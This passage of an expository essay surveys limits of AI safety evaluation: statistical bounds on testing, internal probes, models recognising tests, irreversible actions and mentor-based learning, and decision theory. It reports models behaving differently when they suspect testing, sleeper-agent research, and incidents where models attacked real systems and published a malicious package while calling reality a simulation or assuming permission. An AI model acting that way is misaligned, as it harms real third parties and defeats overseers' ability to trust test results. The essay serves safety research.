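The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. It is easy to make one by taking any model and changing its reply to a prompt that nobody tested. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ prompts of ten words, so every test leaves some out. But the theorem is only worrying if a model could behave well on all the tested prompts and dangerously on many of the others. Researchers can build such models on purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. It is unknown how often ordinary training produces such models, or how often it produces the different goals that fit the same training data.

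The proof does not require models that notice tests, although the paper emphasizes them. Two models that never notice a test can still differ on untested prompts. Noticing matters when the test is very thorough. If the test contained every prompt that users will ever send, only a model that had some clue it was being tested could behave differently in use.

Small systems can be tested completely. For example, testers can run a controller that has no memory and 1,000 possible inputs on every one of those inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify and applies the limit to open-ended use. Santos-Grueiro also thinks tests have some use. Each additional test can rule out more unsafe models, although some always remain.

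### How many tests would reveal a rare failure

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how much an evaluator can learn from a given number of tests. The calculation compares a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same outputs except on certain unsafe inputs. An unsafe input appears with probability e in testing and d in use, and the unsafe model's average loss on these inputs exceeds the safe model's by L. One example is a self-driving car that rarely encountered snow in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region.

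The evaluator runs m random tests and estimates the model's average loss in use, which is dL higher for the unsafe model. With probability (1 − e)^m, no unsafe input comes up and the results look the same for both models. Srivastava applies the two-point bound and finds that the worst-case expected error is at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

Suppose e = 0.0001, d = 0.1 and L = 1, so that the two models' losses in use differ by 0.1.

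| Random tests | Chance of at least one unsafe input | Lower limit on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.009 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.001 |

In general, a 95 per cent chance of seeing an unsafe input takes about 3/e tests.

The formula understates the difficulty by about half. Any estimate's errors for the two models add up to at least dL, so the two-point bound can be raised from dL/4 to dL/2, which is 0.045 after 1,000 tests. An evaluator can nearly reach this limit. If the safe model's loss is 0, she can estimate 0.0475 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.1 after seeing a failure, which gives an expected error of 0.0475 for either model.

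Choosing tests carefully may help, but not in the worst case. Srivastava proves that if the unsafe inputs are scattered unpredictably and make up a fraction ε of all inputs, m tests find one with probability at most mε, however the evaluator chooses them. Scattered inputs would be just as rare in use, so they would do little harm on average. To show that unsafe inputs can be common in use but practically impossible to find in testing, the proof has to assume that someone holds a cryptographic secret that the evaluator lacks.

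Most of the difficulty in the table comes from the difference between e and d. If the evaluator drew her tests from real use, e would also be 0.1, and 29 tests would give her a 95 per cent chance of seeing an unsafe input. OpenAI has tried to approximate this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. They counted the failures and compared their forecasts with what happened after release.

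When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as in the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and the real software, and much less to changes in what users asked.

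Sampling from real use can still miss very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get past this limit by extrapolating. It estimates the probability of a harmful reply to each query, however small, and measures how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as had been tested. The method requires rare failures to follow the same trend as milder ones. Srivastava's unsafe model would not, because it matches the safe model exactly on every input that doesn't trigger the failure, so those inputs give no early warning of it.

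Evaluators also rely on what happens after release. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence comes from the inputs the model receives in actual use, but it arrives too late to prevent a first disaster.

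### Looking inside the model

A probe of the model's internals gives the evaluator an extra observation. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags cases at random.

This number is also the total variation distance between the probe's readings in the two cases, so it can be used in the two-point bound. Suppose the tests give no information about whether a model is safe, and a probe of the whole model flags 85 per cent of unsafe models and 5 per cent of safe ones. Then γ = 0.8, and the lower limit on the evaluator's error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

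Srivastava's own probe works on one input at a time and reports whether the unsafe behaviour is active. If a share p of inputs is unsafe, the probe flags a share q = γp + (1 − specificity). The evaluator can therefore estimate p as

(q − (1 − specificity))/γ.

With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, a flagged share of 13 per cent gives an estimate that 10 per cent of inputs are unsafe. With m inputs, the variance of this estimate is at most 1/(4mγ²), so 1,000 inputs give a standard error of at most 0.02. A probe with γ = 0.1 would need 64 times as many inputs for the same precision.

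The rarity of unsafe inputs in testing no longer matters in this calculation, partly because Srivastava allows this evaluator to sample inputs from real use. With such inputs, the outputs alone would probably reveal the failure within 29 tests, even without the probe. A probe adds most when the harm is not visible in the outputs, as with the faked picture of the diamond, or when it can detect a dangerous mechanism before an unsafe input arrives.

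The evaluator also has to know how often the probe is wrong. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 95 per cent but it is actually 90, the probe flags 10 per cent of a safe model's inputs, and the formula gives an unsafe share of about 6 per cent. If one input in 10,000 is unsafe, even a probe with 95 per cent specificity raises nearly 600 false alarms for each unsafe input it detects. Measuring the sensitivity requires confirmed unsafe cases, which usually come from models that researchers made unsafe on purpose. The probe may work less well on a model that became unsafe in some other way.

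Srivastava also gives a formula for correcting the average loss on flagged inputs, but it does not hold in general. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are unsafe, each causes a loss of 1, other inputs cause none, and the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The formula then gives an average loss of 0.56 on unsafe inputs, when the true average is 1. The paper's estimate of how many samples an evaluator needs depends on this formula, so that estimate is also unreliable.

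*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of oversight, recommends either enabling an evaluator to detect more differences or adding a source of information that the tested system does not control. Probes are an attempt at the first, and server logs kept on a separate machine would be an example of the second.

### When a model takes reality for a simulation

A model under test can face a pair of environments that look alike. In some cybersecurity tests, it has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It should attack if the computers are part of a simulation, but leave them alone if they belong to a real company.

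*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and had explained them mainly as operational failures involving models that believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

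The two environments were distinguishable. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its steps. An internal research model judged 66 per cent of its evidence to be real when it saw each piece separately, compared with 31 per cent while debating the question during the incident.

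These percentages do not measure the bias exactly. The prompt gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation, and the copies had not seen it. Measuring the bias would also require knowing how often the copies would have judged the output of a good simulation to be real. But a reasonable initial belief should weaken as evidence against it accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is independent and twice as likely in reality as in a simulation. After ten pieces the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of reality.

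Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent, and then to almost zero by the time it published the package.

Better evidence changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. At one point, when given clearer signs that the situation was real, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit notice that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

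Even if the environments had been indistinguishable, attacking would have been a bad choice. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and attacking a real company is worth −100. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below about 1 per cent. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to estimate this chance at one point in the transcript, it answered 5 per cent, which makes the average value of attacking about −4. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 per cent or less.

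Stopping is acceptable in both environments, so a designer can reduce the danger by making it easy to stop. In one experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the exercise was replayed from the moment the model found that its target had gone offline, the model always stopped within four turns, whereas it had gone on to attack a real system when it didn't have that option.

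Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had reached a real company's website but assumed it had permission to attack. Additional evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but evidence about permission did. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

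Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one. In training, this assumption is usually correct, as are test results that seem to confirm it. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had correctly said the environment was fake.

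The evaluator may therefore be unable to tell two models apart. One might take harmful actions only when it has good reason to think that nobody can be hurt. The other might decide that it is in a simulation whenever this lets it finish the task. Both could behave the same way in a simulated test, but only the first would avoid harmful actions in reality.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into words, to check whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. In 19 per cent of the steps where the model called its environment simulated, one tool's output included a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, because the tool can invent things. The 19 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives the same sign when a model believes it is in a simulation.

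### How well models recognize tests

Indistinguishability helps an evaluator who wants test results to carry over to real use, even though it is an obstacle for anyone who has to choose between two environments. If t is the total variation distance between a model's input distributions in tests and in use, the rate at which it misbehaves can differ between the two by at most t, so the rates are equal when t is 0.

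For many current tests, t is close to 1. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to distinguish tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. This means t is at least 0.93, so the guarantee is almost worthless. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as questions written like exam questions.

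It also labelled about one in 19 real conversations as a test. Many of these came from people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork, so the mistake would usually be harmless. In the incidents at Anthropic, the same mistake had much higher stakes.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. It scored each of twelve models by the probability that the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

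Both studies asked the models directly, so they measured an ability that a model may not use during a task. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly. The choice of data also affects the scores. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings.

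Replayed conversations are much harder to recognize as tests. In the experiments at OpenAI, three measures of how much GPT-5.2 recognized or reasoned about tests were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues built a simulator that imitated the results of the model's commands. When another model had to say which of two transcripts was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but one judge's failure to find a difference gives only a lower limit on t, because a more capable model might still find one.

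A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines 37 open models and finds that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in response. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that altering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning may not show whether it did.

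*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, suggests how much suspicion of being tested might affect results. In tasks with a hazard, models' written reasoning showed such suspicion in 19 per cent of single-reply episodes and 6 per cent of episodes in which the model acted repeatedly and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and a model was suspicious in one test out of five, its measured unsafe rate would be 36 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without suspicion. But the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always lead to safe behaviour. In one episode, the model wrote that the correct behaviour in a test might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required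 it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

More realistic simulations can remove only some of the clues that a model is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) separates cases where a model recognises a test because the environment is unrealistic from cases where it does so because of the task itself. Better imitations of files, tools and users address the unrealistic environment. But testing how a model would act in a rare and catastrophic situation requires creating that situation, and its rarity may be enough for the model to recognise the test. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids this clue, but they will hardly ever include such a situation.

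## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that learns by trial and error in the real world may not get a second attempt after a failure, because some actions lead to a *trap*, a state from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. Often the only way to find out where an untried action leads is to take it.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step in a room with a door it has never opened. The door locks behind anyone who goes through. In one environment the next room gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the other it gives 0 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a choice of this kind the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The table gives the robot's long-run regret per step.

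| Policy | Next room pays 1 | Next room pays 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go through | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never go through | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go through with probability p | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5p | 0.25 if p = ½ |

If p is the probability that the robot *ever* goes through, the regrets in the two environments add up to 0.5 for every p, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.25. A robot with a fixed one-in-a-million chance of going through at each step will eventually go through, so its p is 1 and its worst-case regret is 0.5.

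Learning does not help the robot, because it observes the same things in both environments until it opens the door. Afterwards it knows which environment it is in, but none of its remaining choices depend on that knowledge. The two-button machine with the case that opens was easier because the agent could still act on what it saw inside.

Wang and Si (2026) prove a version without a safe option in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. In one environment, the first action leads to a permanent reward of 1 and the second to a permanent reward of 0. In the other environment, these rewards are swapped. If a policy takes its less likely action with probability b, its worst-case long-run regret is 1 − b, which is at least ½. The agent visits the starting state only once, so it can never use what it learns there.

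They also give a condition that removes the problem, which is that the environment is *weakly communicating*. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. Known algorithms then bring the average regret down to zero. Everitt and colleagues similarly assumed that their agent could reach any state from any other. Another common assumption is that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that neither assumption is acceptable for a surgical robot or a spacecraft, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real task.

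### Optimal in the end, from wherever the agent is

Research on general reinforcement learning drops such assumptions and requires only that a computer program could generate the environment. Because of traps, no agent can guarantee low regret from the start in all such environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies a less demanding standard. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current position, and *weakly* so if this holds on average over time. A robot locked in the room with reward 0 meets this standard, since no action available there would give it more reward.

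Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, a computable rule for discounting future rewards, and a policy that does not randomize. For any proposed policy, they construct a look-alike environment tailored to it.

In one environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, three downs in a row reduce the value of the agent's future from 0.5 to at most about 0.36. If the agent approaches the optimum, there must be a time T after which it never again goes down three times in a row. A second environment is identical, except that after T the third down in a row and every later down give a reward of 1. Going down forever is then worth at least 0.9² = 0.81. But the agent never tries it, so it sees exactly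 what it saw in the first environment and gets only 0.5.

This proof does not rule out agents that randomize. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs one that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that there is a fixed limit on how far ahead it needs to plan. Its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero, so it loses less and less reward by exploring, but there is no time T after which it has certainly stopped.

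### Priors that make an agent fear every deviation

An agent with a prior does not need to guard against every environment equally. The best-known idealized example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It assigns some probability to every computable environment, with more for those with shorter programs, and maximizes its expected reward. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can keep such an agent in any habit indefinitely.

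Suppose the agent's habit is pressing a button that gives a reward of 0.2 per step. We can take any prior of AIXI's kind and mix in one extra environment, which matches the original prior's predictions as long as the agent keeps to its habit and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The extra environment gets ten times the weight of everything else combined, so its probability is 10/11.

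Any deviation is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would lead to the maximum reward in every other environment. The habit is worth 0.2, so the agent keeps to it. Its observations never change the ten-to-one odds in favor of the extra environment, because that environment and the original prior give the same probability to everything the agent sees.

Leike and Hutter's theorem covers every computable policy whose expected value under the original prior stays above a threshold ε, which can be arbitrarily small (0.1 in the example). It assumes bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations. The resulting *dogmatic prior* still gives a positive probability to every environment in the class, so the agent, unlike Carey's faulty assistant, has not ruled out the truth.

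Choosing this prior means measuring simplicity in an odd programming language. In pure prediction, data eventually outweigh this choice, but an agent that acts may never collect the data it needs. The theorem proves only that such languages exist. A proof that ordinary languages have the same effect would be a much stronger objection to AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent occasionally draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This would eventually break the habit of pressing the button, but it would also send the robot through the door.

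### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this danger affects every agent that meets the forgiving standard. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and can never secure close to the maximum reward forever in its actual environment. Under these assumptions, any given event, in particular the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1.

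The proof uses another look-alike environment. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only seven times, although it keeps getting the opportunity. A second environment could behave identically until the eighth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so in the second it would keep missing much higher rewards. An agent that is optimal in the limit in both must therefore make the eighth attempt, and by the same argument the ninth, and so on. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

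The other possibility is that the danger becomes "inaccessible", meaning that there is no longer a recognizable, endlessly recurring situation in which some fixed course of action would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, on the grounds that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction has lost a great deal of freedom. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program. It also does not suit an agent whose designers have blocked access to every hazard, so the theorem is worrying mainly where real dangers stay within reach. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

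The theorem can also be read as an argument against the standard. One of its three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and realized that he could never safely find out. Few people would call his reasoning defective. A Bayesian agent can also decide to leave a question unsettled. In one of the paper's examples, one action gives a reward of ½, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. There is a 50 per cent chance that the second action never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing it at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1 per cent. Testing again is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops testing with good reason, even though it may be wrong about the second action.

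### What a mentor adds

Someone who already knows where an irreversible action leads can make the two environments distinguishable. In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, the advisor takes a best long-term action with probability above some ε.

Let ε be 0.1. In the bad environment, where the next room gives a reward of 0, the advisor never goes through the door. In the good environment, where the room gives a reward of 1, the advisor goes through with probability at least 0.1 at each decision, taking the robot along. Suppose the robot lets the advisor make up to 44 decisions, and never uses the door if the advisor hasn't gone through by then. In the good environment, the chance that the robot never reaches the next room is at most 0.9⁴⁴, just under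 1 per cent, so its long-run regret is below 0.005. In the bad environment, its long-run regret is 0. The worst-case regret therefore falls from 0.25 to less than 0.005. But if the advisor avoids the door out of habit, whatever is behind it, the robot again can't tell the two environments apart.

Kosoy's full algorithm works with finitely many states and actions, and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but delegates to the advisor whenever any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. It discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so it needs to delegate less and less.

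If the agent plans about h steps ahead, its total regret grows at most as h^(3/4), and the number of decisions it delegates grows roughly as h^(1/4). If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, it therefore delegates about ten times as many decisions, and the bound on its regret per step falls to about a tenth. The regret bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so, ignoring the other factors, the bound is informative only when the agent plans more than a trillion steps ahead.

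Cohen and colleagues' own agent, *Mentee*, does not require finitely many states. It defers to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. If its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy, its probability of deferring falls to zero and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where about one square in five was a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps and outperformed both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so it could still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

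### Occasional help is not always enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider it obvious that an agent without help cannot succeed, since any untried action may lead to paradise or disaster. Their impossibility theorem is about agents that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who may know how to avoid catastrophe with certainty. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's objective is to maximize the product of these probabilities. They prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

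The proof uses thousands of small Heaven-or-Hell problems. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and on average it guesses wrong in half of them. Each wrong action is nearly harmless, but together they give the agent less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

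The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is less arbitrary. For a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. An example is the class of rules that intervene when a reading passes some cutoff, as long as the readings are not too concentrated. (The formal condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with sufficiently spread-out inputs. Both dimensions measure how varied the policies in a class are.)

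They also assume *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the current one, the action's chance of being safe is within L·d of that of the action the mentor would choose now, for some constant L. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar 3.1 mm spot.

The algorithm learns the mentor's policy by asking the mentor questions. Before acting on what it has learned, it looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor took the same action, and if it finds none, it asks the mentor. Its mistakes are therefore rare, and each adds little to the risk of catastrophe. As the number of steps T grows, the total probability of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks both approach zero.

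The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions determine which states they reach, with no resets. It measures regret against a mentor who starts from the same state, so if an agent enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven, every step it spends there adds to its regret. Total regret and the number of questions both grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2024 paper the exponent for questions is (4n+1)/(4n+2). The table shows the share of steps with a question, with the constants set to 1 and the logarithms omitted.

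| Dimensions | 2024 paper, a million steps | 2025 paper, a million steps | 2025 paper, a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 28% |

Most realistic situations need far more than ten dimensions, and the agent has to ask about examples from every region of a space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

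Neither paper requires the mentor to be optimal, but a worse mentor makes the guarantee weaker. If the robot's mentor never opens the door, a robot that stays in the first room forever has zero regret by this measure, even if the next room gives a reward of 1. Kosoy's agent would do better because she assumes more about the advisor. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be best to avoid applications without one.

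The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. In practice this means recognizing every unfamiliar situation, which the 2025 paper calls a major open problem. If two situations seem alike to the agent but require opposite actions, it will not know that it should ask. (A person with an off switch has the same difficulty if the assistant decides when to consult her.)

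### How well trained systems ask for help

Experiments have mostly studied milder cases. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to call for help when they entered one. Their method needed fewer interventions than earlier ones. Somebody can put the object back, so these states are not strictly traps, and the robots could learn from entering them. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduced a harder benchmark in which an agent never meets the expert during training and must decide in unfamiliar conditions when to hand over control.

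Language models can ask for help without any special algorithm, but they do not weigh the benefits against the drawbacks well. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could answer a question themselves or accept a score penalty to consult an expert. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, as they should. But Gemma-4-E4B-it still asked on 56 per cent of trials when every request was certain to lower its score, and five models asked more often when the penalty for waiting was higher. Four models asked slightly less often when told that the expert was more accurate, although asking far more often would have maximized their score. Near a trap, asking too often is safer than asking too rarely, but ignoring the expert's reliability could be dangerous because every guarantee above depends on the mentor's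 competence.

A language model with access to tools can also investigate before it commits to an action. According to *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that gathers information and offers the user clear options, without acting directly, usually gets a perfect score for safety and a high one for helpfulness. Although the training data included models that scored highly on both, training for both goals at once did not produce such agents, and each gain in helpfulness still came with a loss of safety.

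## Decision problems that look alike but reward opposite choices

People disagree about some choices even when they know every relevant probability and payoff. Philosophers have argued about such choices since the 1960s in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They usually argue by counterexample. They describe a case, state which act is rational, and reject any theory that recommends another. Pairs of look-alike cases suit this method because a theory that considers only what two cases have in common must treat them the same way.

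The two main theories differ over what makes an act good. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by what it indicates, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it brings about. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes the evidential value V and the causal value U of an act A as

V(A) = Σ P(K | A)·u(A, K)

U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K).

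Each K is a possible state of the facts outside the chooser's control, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K holds. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of K given that she does A, while causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability of K. The theories can disagree only if her act is evidence about something it does not affect.

### The same figures in two cases

Robert Nozick published the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the woman to take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty.

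*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares Newcomb's problem with a medical case that has the same payoffs. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer. The cancer affects 99 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the chooser, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares model this case just by renaming the parts of their model of Newcomb's problem.

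| Newcomb's problem | Lesion case | Chance of the million | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Refrain from smoking | 99% | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Smoke | 1% | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 |

Evidential theory uses only the figures in the last two columns, so it must treat both cases alike. It recommends taking one box and not smoking. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes and smoking, because the chooser's act does not change q, the probability that the million is already there or that she will escape the cancer. Forgoing the sure 1,000 is therefore worth 1,000,000q, and taking it is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000.

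Many people would like to take one box *and* smoke, but neither evidential nor causal decision theory allows this. The two cases are identical in the features that evidential theory uses. Causal theory also considers what causes what, but that doesn't distinguish the cases either, because in both an earlier fact about the chooser influences her act and determines whether she gets the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the cases nevertheless differ. Before the prediction, a causal theorist would sign a binding promise to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill it. She would not sign a promise to avoid smoking, because signing would not affect the lesion. Under their own proposal, *functional decision theory*, a chooser asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different answer. The predictor has a model of that procedure, so a different answer would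 mean a different prediction. The lesion contains no such model, so a different answer would leave it unchanged. The chooser therefore takes one box and smokes.

A predictor does not need to model anyone's reasoning, however. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so a predictor can beat chance by knowing only where people come from. Functional decision theory would then apparently treat the prediction like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. If a gradual series of cases connects a lesion to a full simulation of the chooser, the theory's recommendation must change abruptly somewhere in the series, which MacAskill finds implausible. But anyone who wants opposite answers at the two ends must accept a change somewhere between them, so this objection applies to the popular pair of verdicts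 as much as to the theory.

### Can introspection tell the cases apart?

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory by pointing out that the lesion leads people to smoke through their desires. If the chooser notices an urge to smoke, a "tickle", she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion feels the urge and nobody else does. If she feels the urge, her chance of escaping the cancer is 1 per cent whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth 11,000 and refraining is worth 10,000. If she doesn't feel it, the values are 991,000 and 990,000. Smoking is better by 1,000 in both cases, so evidential theory now recommends it.

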